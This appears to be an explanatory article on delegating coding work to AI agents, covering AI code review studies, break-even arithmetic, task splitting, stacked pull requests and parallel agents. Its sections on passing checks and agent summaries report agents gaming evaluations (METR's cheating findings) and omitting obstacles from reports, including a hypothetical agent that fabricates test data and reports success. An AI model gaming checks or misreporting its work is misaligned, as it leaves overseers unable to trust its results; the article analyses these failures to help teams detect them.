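More computing power improves all four to some degree. With it, developers can run millions of tests on random inputs, have several AI models read the same change, and generate proofs that would take people years to write. Imperfect checks are still useful, because an agent that finds and repairs most of its mistakes can handle much longer tasks.

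### A proof of 17 million lines

The clearest success comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that he found it with the company's AI. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language for formal proofs. At ten seconds a line, reading it would take one person more than 20 years of full-time work. The next day, Lean's community certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

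Nobody had to read the 17 million lines, because Lean's core checker, a fairly small program, accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A single invalid step fails the whole check. People still had to confirm that the final statement was the Riemann hypothesis, that its definitions were the usual ones, and that the proof assumed nothing extra. The statement fits in a sentence: apart from known exceptions at the negative even numbers, every zero of the Riemann zeta function has real part one half. Mathematicians had agreed on its meaning long before anyone could prove it.

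A 76,000-line version followed five days later, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein (2026) confirmed both by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Either version is enough to prove the theorem, but in software the difference in length would matter a great deal because someone has to maintain the code.

Some programs have specifications almost as short. A compiler, for example, must produce instructions that do what the original program does. When an agent translates or reorganises existing code, the old version can serve as the specification, since the new one should behave the same way. A firm can also prove one important property without specifying everything else, for instance that no customer can open another customer's invoices.

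Even a simple specification can be incomplete, though. A sorting program should return the items it received, in order. If the specification requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. A proof that this program meets the specification would be valid even though the program is useless, and a person would have to notice the missing requirement.

Most everyday software is much harder to specify. A full specification of an online shop would have to cover refunds, discounts, tax rules and customers who press "buy" twice, and it might be as long as the program itself.

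A formal proof can't show why someone wanted a change, and AI reviewers rarely ask. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how often the reason matters, based on 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects up to November 2025. When people reviewed other people's code, 31% of their opening comments were attempts to understand the change, such as asking why the author had removed a component. More than 95% of AI agents' opening comments instead suggested improvements or pointed out possible defects.

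### How many defects AI reviewers find

AI reviewers don't need a complete specification, so developers can use them on almost any code. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) measured how many defects these reviewers find. They took 174 real bugs from 11 Python projects, traced each to the pull request that introduced it, and had AI reviewers examine that pull request.

The best systems, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third of the bugs, including nearly half of the severe ones and about a quarter of the medium-severity ones. Google's Gemini Code Assist, a commercial product, found only 8.1%, although AI judges rated 78% of its comments as useful. A team using such a tool could easily conclude from its many sensible comments that it was catching most bugs.

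Current models are much stronger than the ones in this test, so the figures probably understate what AI reviewers can do now. But Pereira and colleagues made the test easier by using an AI model to remove bugs it judged impossible to spot from the code change alone.

All 174 bugs had got into the projects, so whatever review the developers did at the time had missed them. Finding a third of these would be a valuable addition to human review. But the test includes none of the bugs that human reviewers caught, so it can't show what would happen if a team stopped using human reviewers. Pereira and colleagues recommend using AI reviewers to assist people, not to decide which changes to accept.

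*Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared ChatGPT with human reviewers on 179 pull requests. It found that about 40% of the additional issues ChatGPT raised were meaningful, so someone still had to separate these from the rest.

AI reviewers do far worse when a mistake isn't in the code. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) studied the files in which developers tell agents how to work on a project. In one such file, developers told agents to use a version of the Go programming language that didn't exist yet. Tests don't usually catch outdated or unnecessary rules. Yang and colleagues collected 1,962 concerns that human reviewers had raised in 468 pull requests and that proved valid when checked. Three AI tools with access to the full projects found only 1.3% to 3.9% of them.

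These files are an extreme case, and a review can be useful without matching human comments. The result still matters for coding agents, because a bad rule can affect everything an agent later does in the project.

### What developers do with the comments

Estimates of how often developers act on AI reviewers' comments range from 17% to 73%, mostly because researchers count different things. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied replies to CodeRabbit in 239 projects. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined whether developers marked comments as resolved in 341 projects.

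| Study | AI comments studied | What counted as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | 88,011 code suggestions | The merged code included the suggestion or something close to it | 16.6% |
| Lin and colleagues | 31,073 comments with a reply | The developer accepted the suggestion | 36.4% |
| Cynthia and colleagues | 54,713 comments | Someone marked the thread as resolved | 54.8% (Codex) to 72.9% (Copilot) |

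The highest figures are the least informative, since a developer can mark a thread as resolved without changing anything. The CodeRabbit figure leaves out about 90% of the tool's comments because nobody replied to them, though developers may have followed some of these and ignored others. The 16.6% figure understates usefulness, because in a sample of suggestions that developers didn't adopt, 24% had led to a different fix.

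Zhong and colleagues also applied their strict measure to human reviewers, whose suggestions had an adoption rate of 56.5%. But people made only 25,673 suggestions, so developers adopted almost as many from people (about 14,500) as from agents (about 14,600). Agents made five unused suggestions for each one that developers adopted, compared with less than one for human reviewers.

Many of the unused comments were false alarms. In the CodeRabbit data, about 24% of comments that received a reply described a problem that didn't exist. In one case, the tool warned that a page would keep loading results forever, but the developer explained that the server already controlled when to stop. Each false alarm takes someone's time, and developers who have dismissed many of them may read later comments less carefully.

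Technically sound but unwanted comments, such as a request for thorough error handling in a prototype, made up 42% of the rejections. Over two years, developers accepted a growing share of CodeRabbit's comments. Among the comments they rejected, the share that were invalid fell and the share that conflicted with their intentions rose. The tool seems to have become better at analyzing code but not much better at identifying what developers wanted.

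### Faster reviews and fewer readers

AI review seems to save time. In *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) examined 1.02 million pull requests from 207 projects. Review time fell from 8.5 to 6 days per thousand lines of code in projects that adopted AI reviewers gradually, and from 10.4 to 5.9 days in those that adopted agents rapidly once they became available. It did not clearly change in a third group, which had relied heavily on earlier AI reviewers.

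Some of the time saved came from people looking less closely. When agents started the review, they usually posted a summary of the change, and a person replied with a single short comment. One reviewer wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me", and the project merged it.

The study did not find that review quality improved along with speed, but it measured quality only through warning signs, such as very large changes. The sign that increased most was one reviewer handling at least half of an author's pull requests. This happens almost automatically when a single AI tool reviews everything, so the increase is weak evidence that more defects got through.

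Meta has gone further and lets software approve some changes. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, called RADAR, which checks most agent-written changes in stages. Fixed rules exclude sensitive code, and a trained model estimates the risk that the change will cause an incident. An AI reviewer must then find only safe kinds of edit, such as removing unused code, and rate its confidence as at least eight out of ten. A change that fails any stage goes to a person.

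RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and put over 331,000 of them into use. The median time that changes spent waiting for and undergoing review was 35% lower than for changes that people reviewed. Developers reverted RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and the rate of production incidents was a fiftieth as high.

The system approves only changes that look safe, so its low incident rate doesn't show that it reviews better than people do. For example, Adams and colleagues say the risk model can catch 60% of the changes that cause incidents by flagging 10% of all changes. The remaining 90% would then cause 40% of the incidents, so their incident rate would be less than half the average even if nobody reviewed them. Still, Meta has found that many routine changes can be merged without human review and with little visible harm.

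How far other firms can follow depends on how well they can recognise risky changes. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) reports on a similar model at Amazon's Prime Video, where about 5% of changes cause incidents. The model caught 78.8% of the risky changes, and 92.6% of the changes it flagged were risky. If those rates held for 1,000 changes, it would miss 11 of the 50 risky ones and raise three false alarms. Adding the number of changed lines as an input made its predictions worse, so short changes aren't necessarily safe.

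A miss rate of one in five may be acceptable where developers can quickly undo a change, but not where one mistake could expose customers' bank details. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) therefore recommends that high-risk changes go through several independent checks, approval by the code's owner and a trial release, and that documentation changes get far less scrutiny.

### Passing the check without doing the work

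Automated checks are less trustworthy on long tasks. An agent sometimes meets the test for success without doing what was asked, for example by exploiting a weakness in the scoring. Metavert, citing METR's May 2026 *Frontier Risk Report*, reports that on tasks of more than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the runs scored as successes to be illegitimate. If the automated scores put an agent's success rate on such tasks at 50%, the true rate would be 42% or lower.

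This can happen even if agents cheat no more often on long tasks. Suppose an agent passes illegitimately in 5% of its attempts at tasks of any length. If it genuinely completes 90% of short tasks, one in 19 of its passes on them is illegitimate. If it genuinely completes only 25% of long tasks, the share rises to one in six. A pass is therefore weaker evidence of genuine completion on harder tasks, even if the agent and the quality of the tests stay the same.

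The problem became so severe with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that METR (2026) couldn't produce a reliable time horizon for it in June. Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested in its standard harness. Its 50% horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | about 11 hours |
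| Leave them out | about 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest estimate is close to that of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from four months earlier. According to R&D World, the middle estimate's confidence interval is very wide, from 13 to 11,400 hours, because leaving out the cheating attempts removed the data for several long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates reliable.

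Someone who saw only the automatic scores would have concluded that Sol could complete tasks requiring more than six weeks' work half the time. METR discovered that this was wrong because people still check the runs that its software and staff flag as suspicious. METR also had access to Sol's unedited reasoning, which a firm reviewing an agent's pull request may not have.

Tests can still be useful for long tasks. A firm can hide some tests from the agent, prevent it from changing the scoring, and have people inspect a sample of the passes. But illegitimate passes may be more or less common in the firm's own work than on a benchmark, so it would have to inspect a sample of its own passes to know how far to trust them.

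### What the agent's summary leaves out

Reviewers who can't read a whole change often start with the agent's own account of it, which may be incomplete. In November, OpenAI (2026) reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that its new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions.

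Suppose a developer asks an agent to write an import tool and test it on a customer's data, but the data file is missing. The agent makes up sample data, tests the tool on that, and reports that the import works. Every sentence in the summary could be true, and the tests would pass. The reviewer would have no reason to suspect that the tool had never handled the customer's data, which might use a different date format.

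Better instructions help, so every team should probably use them, but they don't help a reviewer identify which of the remaining summaries are incomplete. It is more dependable to have the harness produce part of the report from its own record of the work. The harness already has the results of every tool call, so it can list missing files, failed commands and skipped tests whether or not the agent mentions them. The reviewer then only has to judge which of these problems matter.

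### When two checkers miss the same defects

If one check isn't good enough, an obvious answer is to add another. How much this helps depends on whether the two miss the same defects. Suppose each of two checkers misses 20% of defects. The share that gets past both is 20% multiplied by the second checker's miss rate on the defects that the first one missed:

| Second checker's miss rate on defects the first missed | Defects that get past both |
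|---|---|
| 20% (independent) | 4% |
| 40% | 8% |
| 60% | 12% |
| 100% (the same blind spots) | 20% |

Five independent checkers of this quality would let only 0.03% of defects through, but five that share the same blind spots would still let through 20%. Running more checks is cheap, but firms gain little from adding checks that resemble the ones they already have.

An agent that reviews its own code is the most worrying case, because the defects that remain are mostly ones it didn't notice while writing. In the review conversations Zhong and colleagues studied, agents rarely reviewed agents' code, but in 94% of the cases where they did, the reviewer was the agent that had written it. Tests written by the agent have the same weakness. If it misreads "within five days" as five working days, it will probably make the same mistake in the code and the tests, and the tests will pass.

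Using a model from another company to review code should help, but there is little evidence on how much. In *Autonomous Code Review* (2026), one company's model fixed problems from GitHub, another company's model reviewed the fixes, and the first model decided which changes to make. In the 40 runs that finished, the review didn't change any results on a set of hidden tests. The experiment covered only 12 problems, and the reviews may have improved the code in ways the tests didn't measure. The reviewer may also have found real faults but had its advice rejected by the first model.

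The study of instruction files included tools from three different developers. Together, the tools found at most about 9% of the concerns that people had raised, and that figure assumes no two tools found the same concern.

A person and an AI reviewer may catch more together than two similar AI reviewers would, because people and AI seem to miss different things. AI systems found a third of the bugs in CR-Bench that had got past human developers, while people noticed outdated and unnecessary rules that AI tools missed. But a person who reads the AI's verdict first and adds a short approval is likely to miss whatever the AI missed. If the person instead works out from the original request what could go wrong before opening the AI's comments, the review takes longer but gives the team an independent second check.

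## How large a task to delegate

Delegating a task to an agent is worthwhile only if it saves more human time than it takes to write the instructions and carefully review the result. A developer can estimate whether it will from a few rough numbers, and then work out how finely to divide a larger job.

### The break-even success rate

Suppose a person would need time T to do a task alone. If they delegate it, they spend time s specifying it and time r reviewing the result. The agent succeeds with probability p, and if it fails, the person does the task from scratch. The average human time is:

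s + r + (1 − p) × T

This is less than T if:

p > (s + r) / T

Delegating a two-hour task that takes 15 minutes to specify and 30 minutes to review saves time on average only if the agent succeeds more than 37.5% of the time (45/120). According to OpenAI's internal figures, agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in March 2026 and 46% in October. At those rates, delegating this task would have wasted about 17 minutes on average in March and saved about 10 in October.

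The threshold is lower if the person can use part of a failed attempt. If repairing the agent's draft takes one hour and starting over takes two, delegating takes at most 105 minutes and saves time at any success rate.

Failures that the reviewer misses raise the threshold. If review misses a share m of failures and each one later costs C in human time, the condition becomes:

p > 1 − (T − s − r) / ((1 − m) × T + m × C)

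For the same two-hour task, this gives:

| Cost of a missed failure | Break-even rate if review misses 20% of failures | Break-even rate if review misses 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 10 hours | 65% | 76% |
| 40 hours | 87% | 93% |
| 100 hours | 94% | 97% |

An agent that is reliable enough for a settings page may therefore be far too unreliable for a payment system, even if both tasks take two hours. Much depends on how easily someone can undo the change. In *The Code Review Bottleneck Is You*, Danjou proposes automatically merging routine updates that pass their checks and saving deep review for changes that affect behaviour, touch shared code or are hard to roll back.

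The table unfairly compares the agent with a person who never makes such mistakes. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with 2,275 by people. The agents' changes were about as likely as people's to introduce bugs, or less likely. However, the agents mostly did repetitive, well-structured work, so they may not do as well on other work.

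### Whose time, and whose success rate?

T is the time this person would need, and it can be short for someone who knows the code. A maintainer who could fix a fault in 20 minutes saves no time by spending 10 minutes explaining it and 10 checking the result, even if the agent never fails. A newcomer who would need two hours for the same fix might save a lot of time, although they would probably also take longer to review the agent's work.

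Developers already seem to reason this way. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. They found that 59% work without an agent when doing the task themselves would be faster or easier, and 38% do so when guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort than the task. About half work without one when they want to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill. The formula leaves out this last reason because it counts only the time spent on the current task.

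A team can estimate p by logging, for each delegated task, the expected human time, the time spent on instructions and review, and whether the result was usable. The log needs to separate different kinds of work, because success rates at OpenAI ranged from 25% to 79% depending on the type. A small sample is enough only when the observed success rate is far from the threshold. If 15 of 20 similar tasks succeed, the true rate is probably between 50% and 90%. That whole range is above a threshold of 37.5%, but a threshold of 87% falls within it, so the sample can't show whether the true rate is high enough.

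### Dividing eight hours of work

With larger jobs, users must also decide how much work the agent should do between checks. For example, a job might take a person eight hours, and the agent's success rate might follow METR's curve with a 50% horizon of 8 hours and a steepness of 0.8. That agent would succeed on 50% of eight-hour tasks, 75% of two-hour tasks and 90% of half-hour tasks.

As in the step model, splitting the job doesn't help without checks along the way. Four two-hour pieces all succeed only 32% of the time, compared with 50% for the job as a single task. (This treats the pieces as ordinary, independent two-hour tasks, which they may not be.)

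Checks between the pieces change the result. Suppose a review takes 5 minutes plus 10 minutes for each hour of task length, always gives the right verdict, and sends failed pieces back to the agent until they succeed. For n pieces, the average human time in minutes is:

(5n + 80) / S(8/n)

The second column below shows the results. The third shows them if a person takes over any piece that fails once, and the last also includes 10 minutes to specify each piece.

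| Pieces | Human time if the agent retries | Human time if a person redoes failures | The same, with 10 minutes of specifying per piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 hours | 170 minutes | 325 minutes | 335 minutes |
| 2 of 4 hours | 142 | 265 | 285 |
| 4 of 2 hours | 133 | 219 | 259 |
| 8 of 1 hour | 143 | 196 | 276 |
| 16 of 30 minutes | 177 | 207 | 367 |

Very large pieces leave the reviewer reading a lot of failed work, while the fixed five minutes per review add up if the pieces are very small. Size matters less between these extremes. If the agent retries, any size from one to four hours is within 10 minutes of the best result, so a developer who misjudges the horizon by a factor of two will lose little time.

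As agents improve, the best piece size grows more slowly than their horizon. If the horizon grows from 8 hours to 32, the best piece grows from two hours to four, and human time falls from 133 minutes to about 107. Even an agent that never failed would need 85 minutes of review for the whole job, so most of the possible saving has already happened.

### Where the example is too optimistic

Retries are less useful in practice than in the second column, because an agent that has failed a task once will often fail it again. The third column shows the results if a second attempt is never worth making. The best piece size is then one hour instead of two, because a person has to redo each failed piece, and a smaller piece takes less time to redo. Real cases should lie between the two columns.

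Larger pieces make more sense when each one takes time to specify. If each piece takes 10 minutes to specify, the best size in the last column is again two hours. Some pieces need only a sentence, while others need an explanation of what the agent got wrong last time. One developer told Wu and colleagues about spending "more time explaining the codebase and correcting assumptions".

Reviewers also miss defects, and splitting a job into more pieces gives them more chances to miss one. Suppose they miss 20% of failures regardless of the size of the change. Once the reviewer has accepted everything, a job done in one piece is correct 83% of the time, and a job split into four is correct 77% of the time. If reviewers miss 10% of failures in the smaller pieces instead, the split job is correct 88% of the time. Splitting therefore makes the result more dependable only if small changes are easier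 to check. They probably are, since 55% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey had difficulty reviewing large or multi-file changes.

Finally, pieces interact. Two pieces can each work alone but conflict when a developer combines them, most visibly when they change the same lines. Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *AgenticFlict*, tried merging 107,026 agent pull requests that maintainers had not merged, and 27.7% of them conflicted with the project's current code. The rate depended on the number of lines added and deleted:

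| Typical number of changed lines | Share with a merge conflict |
|---|---|
| 2 | 10% |
| 25 | almost 30% |
| 46 to 185 | 32% to 33% |

Very small changes conflict much less often, but splitting a 100-line change into four of 25 lines barely lowers each piece's conflict rate. If the four conflicted independently, the chance of at least one conflict would be about three in four. The study covers only unmerged pull requests, some of which may have failed because of conflicts, so rates for ordinary work are probably lower. But it also counts only overlapping edits, so it misses incompatible changes that merge smoothly, such as when one piece stores prices in cents and another reads them as dollars.

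### Which pull requests maintainers merge

Some tasks are also safer to delegate than others of the same size. Much of the evidence comes from AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests by five agents: Codex, Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026) studied 33,596 of them in projects with more than 100 stars, GitHub's version of bookmarks. Maintainers merged 71% overall, but the rate varied by type of task:

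| Type of task | Share merged |
|---|---|
| Documentation | 84% |
| Settings for automatic building and testing | 79% |
| Build configuration | 74% |
| Bug fixes | 64% |
| Performance improvements | 55% |

All five agents did better on documentation than on performance, so people's choice of agent for each kind of work doesn't fully explain the difference. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues likewise found that narrow, well-defined tasks had higher and steadier merge rates than tasks that needed a lot of context. One likely reason is that anyone can tell whether a paragraph of documentation is accurate, whereas a performance improvement has to be measured and may slow something else down.

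Merge rates also varied by agent. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) found that maintainers merged 92% of Codex's documentation changes and 68% of its performance changes, compared with 61% and 27% for Copilot. These figures don't show which agent is better now, because different people and projects use the two agents and the data end in August 2025.

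Ehsani and colleagues found that unmerged pull requests tended to be larger and to touch more files, but size had a weaker effect than the advice to keep changes small might suggest. In a random pair of one merged and one unmerged pull request, the unmerged one has more changed lines about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if size were unrelated to merging. The number of failed automatic checks distinguished the two groups better, and each additional failed check lowered the odds of merging by about 15%.

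The paper also reports that each additional changed line lowers the odds of merging by about 1%, but this must be a mistake. Its coefficient implies a reduction of about 0.3% per thousand lines, with other factors held constant. A few very large pull requests may have moved that estimate closer to zero. Even so, the data give little support for a strict limit on changed lines.

Pull requests with more commits are also less likely to be merged, according to *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026). This may be because pull requests with problems go through repeated attempts to fix them. In the same study, maintainers merged 77% of agents' pull requests and 83% of people's.

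### Why a merge rate is not a success rate

These merge rates can't be used directly as p in the break-even formula, because many rejections have nothing to do with the quality of the code. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, inspected 353 rejected pull requests by hand. Only 36% were clear failures by the agent. Another 31% had causes such as duplicated work or inactivity, and 33% had no visible reason. Maintainers rejected 37% of all the pull requests in the data, so if the same shares hold for all rejections, clear agent failures make up about 13% of the total.

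In 15% of merged pull requests, a reviewer had asked for changes or made some personally, so the merged work wasn't always the agent's alone. Nobody can tell how carefully maintainers looked at the other merged pull requests, because 91% of the pull requests that Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran studied had no recorded review comments.

Some rejections can be avoided before the agent starts. Of 600 rejected pull requests that Ehsani and colleagues examined, 142 duplicated work in another pull request and 24 added something the maintainers didn't want. A quick search for existing work would have prevented more rejections than better programming, since 34 pull requests were rejected mainly because the code was wrong or incomplete and another 99 failed builds or tests.

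Clear acceptance criteria can prevent others. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* recommends requiring a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new. A developer can write this requirement into the task, giving the agent a definite goal that the reviewer can check. The guide also lists signs that a pull request should be smaller, such as changes to more than five unrelated files or a purpose that doesn't fit in one sentence. A developer can check for the second sign just as well before delegating the task.

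### Where to put the checkpoints

The example spaced its checks evenly, but mistakes don't occur evenly. In the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues examined, the decisive mistake typically came about a quarter of the way through, often because of an unchecked assumption. The developers in Wu and colleagues' survey intervene for similar reasons:

| Reason for intervening | Share of developers |
|---|---|
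| The agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction | 65% |
| It chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach | 54% |
| It changed more than requested | 51% |
| It was about to modify files it should not touch | 35% |
| It was about to run a risky or destructive command | 34% |

By reading a written plan, a person can spot the two most common problems before the agent changes any code. Suppose half of the agent's failures on the eight-hour job come from misunderstanding it, and five minutes spent reading the plan corrects every misunderstanding. The success rate on the whole job rises from 50% to 67%, and human time falls from 170 minutes to about 133. That is as good as splitting the job into four. A reader won't catch every misunderstanding in a real plan, but reading it takes so little time that it is worthwhile even if it catches only some.

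Later checkpoints should come before steps that are hard to undo. In the survey, 65% of respondents wanted the agent to stop before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to stop when the instructions were ambiguous. Among developers who had intervened because an agent used too much time or money, 63% wanted a check-in when it went over budget, compared with 20% of the others.

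Frequent permission requests are easy to approve without reading, so they are a poor substitute for a few well-placed checks. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action, such as running commands or opening sensitive files, without looking closely. Those who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve actions with less scrutiny.

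Software can force an agent to stop for approval at important points. Many harnesses support hooks, which are small programs that run automatically at fixed moments. A hook could block any edit to the payments folder until a person approves it. A developer quoted in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) preferred hooks to written instructions because an agent may give instructions less weight as its context fills up, whereas a hook "fires every time".

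A checkpoint should also give the agent a sound place to return to. Osmani recommends saving each self-contained change as its own commit. If the third piece of a job goes wrong, the developer can discard it without losing the first two.

### Stacks of small pull requests

Stacked pull requests apply the same idea to review. A developer or agent splits a large change into layers, each in its own pull request that builds on the one below. Reviewers see only what each layer adds. GitHub's documentation recommends stacks for agents, which can finish one task and start the next without waiting for approval. InfoQ (2026) quotes developer Joe Buza, who tells agents to keep each layer under 200 lines and have it "do one logical thing and make sense on its own".

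When GitHub made stacked pull requests generally available in October, it reported that projects using them merged 9% more code than comparable projects, and that the most active ones merged changes 5% faster (*Stacked pull requests generally available*, 2026). GitHub was evaluating its own feature, and the first teams to try it may have been improving anyway. Merging more code also doesn't mean that it was reviewed better.

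An independent study of an older system found less favourable results. *How Developers Use Relation Chains in Gerrit-Based Review Ecosystems* (Belhouchette, Chouchen and colleagues, 2026) examined 29,580 stacks in 15 open-source projects. A change in a stack typically took 2.6 times as long to merge as a standalone change of the same size. A third of the stacked changes were moved onto a different base during review, and projects with strict rules ran five to twenty times as many automatic checks on them.

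But this doesn't show that stacks slow teams down. The study compares each layer with an unrelated change, whereas a fair test would compare a whole stack with the single large pull request it replaced. A layer also can't merge until everything below it has merged, even if reviewers approve it quickly.

Tall stacks of pull requests multiply the fixed overhead of review, as the 16 half-hour pieces in the example do. Sweers (2026), in *Stop Sending Tall PR Stacks*, complains that a stack of 15 means 15 times the automatic checks and reviews. He suggests a maximum of about five, and would usually prefer one pull request that reviewers can read commit by commit.

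For agents, the bigger risk is mistaking a stack for a series of checkpoints. Suppose an agent builds four two-hour layers before anyone looks at them, and a fault in one layer spoils everything above it. With a 75% success rate per layer, only about two of the four will be usable on average. The reviewer should at least start at the bottom and stop at the first serious fault. Reviewing the first layer before the agent builds on it is safer still. Belhouchette and colleagues found that stacks with a lot of review activity on the bottom change also tended to have a lot on the later ones. This is consistent with problems spreading upwards, though some stacks may simply be harder throughout.

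### How many agents one person can follow

While one agent works, a developer can start another. Research on robots offers a rule of thumb for how far this can go. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes earlier work on "fan-out", the number of robots one person can control:

fan-out ≈ time a robot can work alone / time it needs from the person

In that earlier work, the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight.

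Suppose a coding agent needs 20 minutes for work that would take a person an hour. A two-hour task takes the agent 40 minutes and, under the earlier assumptions, takes 25 minutes to review, so the fan-out is 1.6. An eight-hour task takes the agent 160 minutes and 85 minutes to review, so the fan-out is 1.9. Longer tasks barely raise the fan-out because they also take longer to review. If good automated tests cut the review of a two-hour task to five minutes, the fan-out rises to eight.

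Most developers' reports fall between these figures. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 experienced users of parallel agents, most of whom ran two to four at once. Tessl reports a Jellyfish analysis in which even very experienced engineers reached their limit at about four agents. Fatigue may set a lower limit than the formula does. Osmani (2026), in *Your parallel Agent limit*, recalls Willison saying that running four agents wore him out by 11 in the morning.

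But the limit can change quickly. Duthu (2026) reports in *How Agents Work With Parallel Agents* that in March he capped himself at two agents because a third was too much to keep track of. Eleven weeks later he sometimes ran a dozen and felt less frazzled, but reviewing their code had become the bottleneck. Danjou runs seven sessions and finds that he can use only as much of their output as he can review before switching between sessions wears him down.

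Better tools can make agents easier to follow. Long and colleagues built one that works out which tasks depend on each other and shows which agents are waiting for an answer. They tested it on 16 developers, who each did similar sets of short coding tasks with and without it. With the tool, the developers completed 63% more tasks per minute and ran 3.3 agents at their busiest moment, up from 2.3. But they didn't feel significantly more in control, or more successful at redirecting agents that had gone wrong. The tool helped them notice when an agent needed attention, which is a different problem from judging its work.

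Parallel agents also need independent tasks. Four layers of a stack can't all start at once, and four agents editing the same files will produce the conflicts that Ogenrwot and Businge measured. Separate bug fixes in different parts of a project suit parallel work better than pieces of one large feature.

### What the three views would advise

Someone who expects errors to compound would plan for some pieces to fail and remain broken. In the eight-hour example, they would split the task into one-hour pieces and check each one before the next begins. They would also be the most reluctant to let an agent keep building on unreviewed work.

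Someone who thinks the limit is rising fast would accept the method but distrust any fixed answer. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the agent's 8-hour horizon becomes 32 hours in about seven months, and two-hour pieces become four-hour ones. On this view, a team should repeat the calculation with each major new model and occasionally try a task that seems slightly too large, because otherwise it won't find out that its limit is out of date.

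Someone who thinks human review limits how fast work gets done would try to shorten the reviews. In the example, cutting reading time from 10 minutes per hour of work to 5 reduces human time from 133 minutes to 79, even if the agent doesn't improve. Quadrupling the agent's horizon instead reduces it only to 107. Shorter reviews help only if they catch as many faults, so the saving has to come from clearer changes and better tests rather than skimming. The same person would also run only as many agents in parallel as their reviewers can handle.

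All three would start with tasks that have a definite test for success and are easy to undo, and would want a person to read the plan before the agent starts a large job. They could also agree to delegate some very long tasks, such as translating a program that comes with thousands of good tests. An agent can work on that for days because the tests catch mistakes before it builds much on them. With a vague request, a person may need to check the work after the first half hour, even if the whole task takes only an afternoon.
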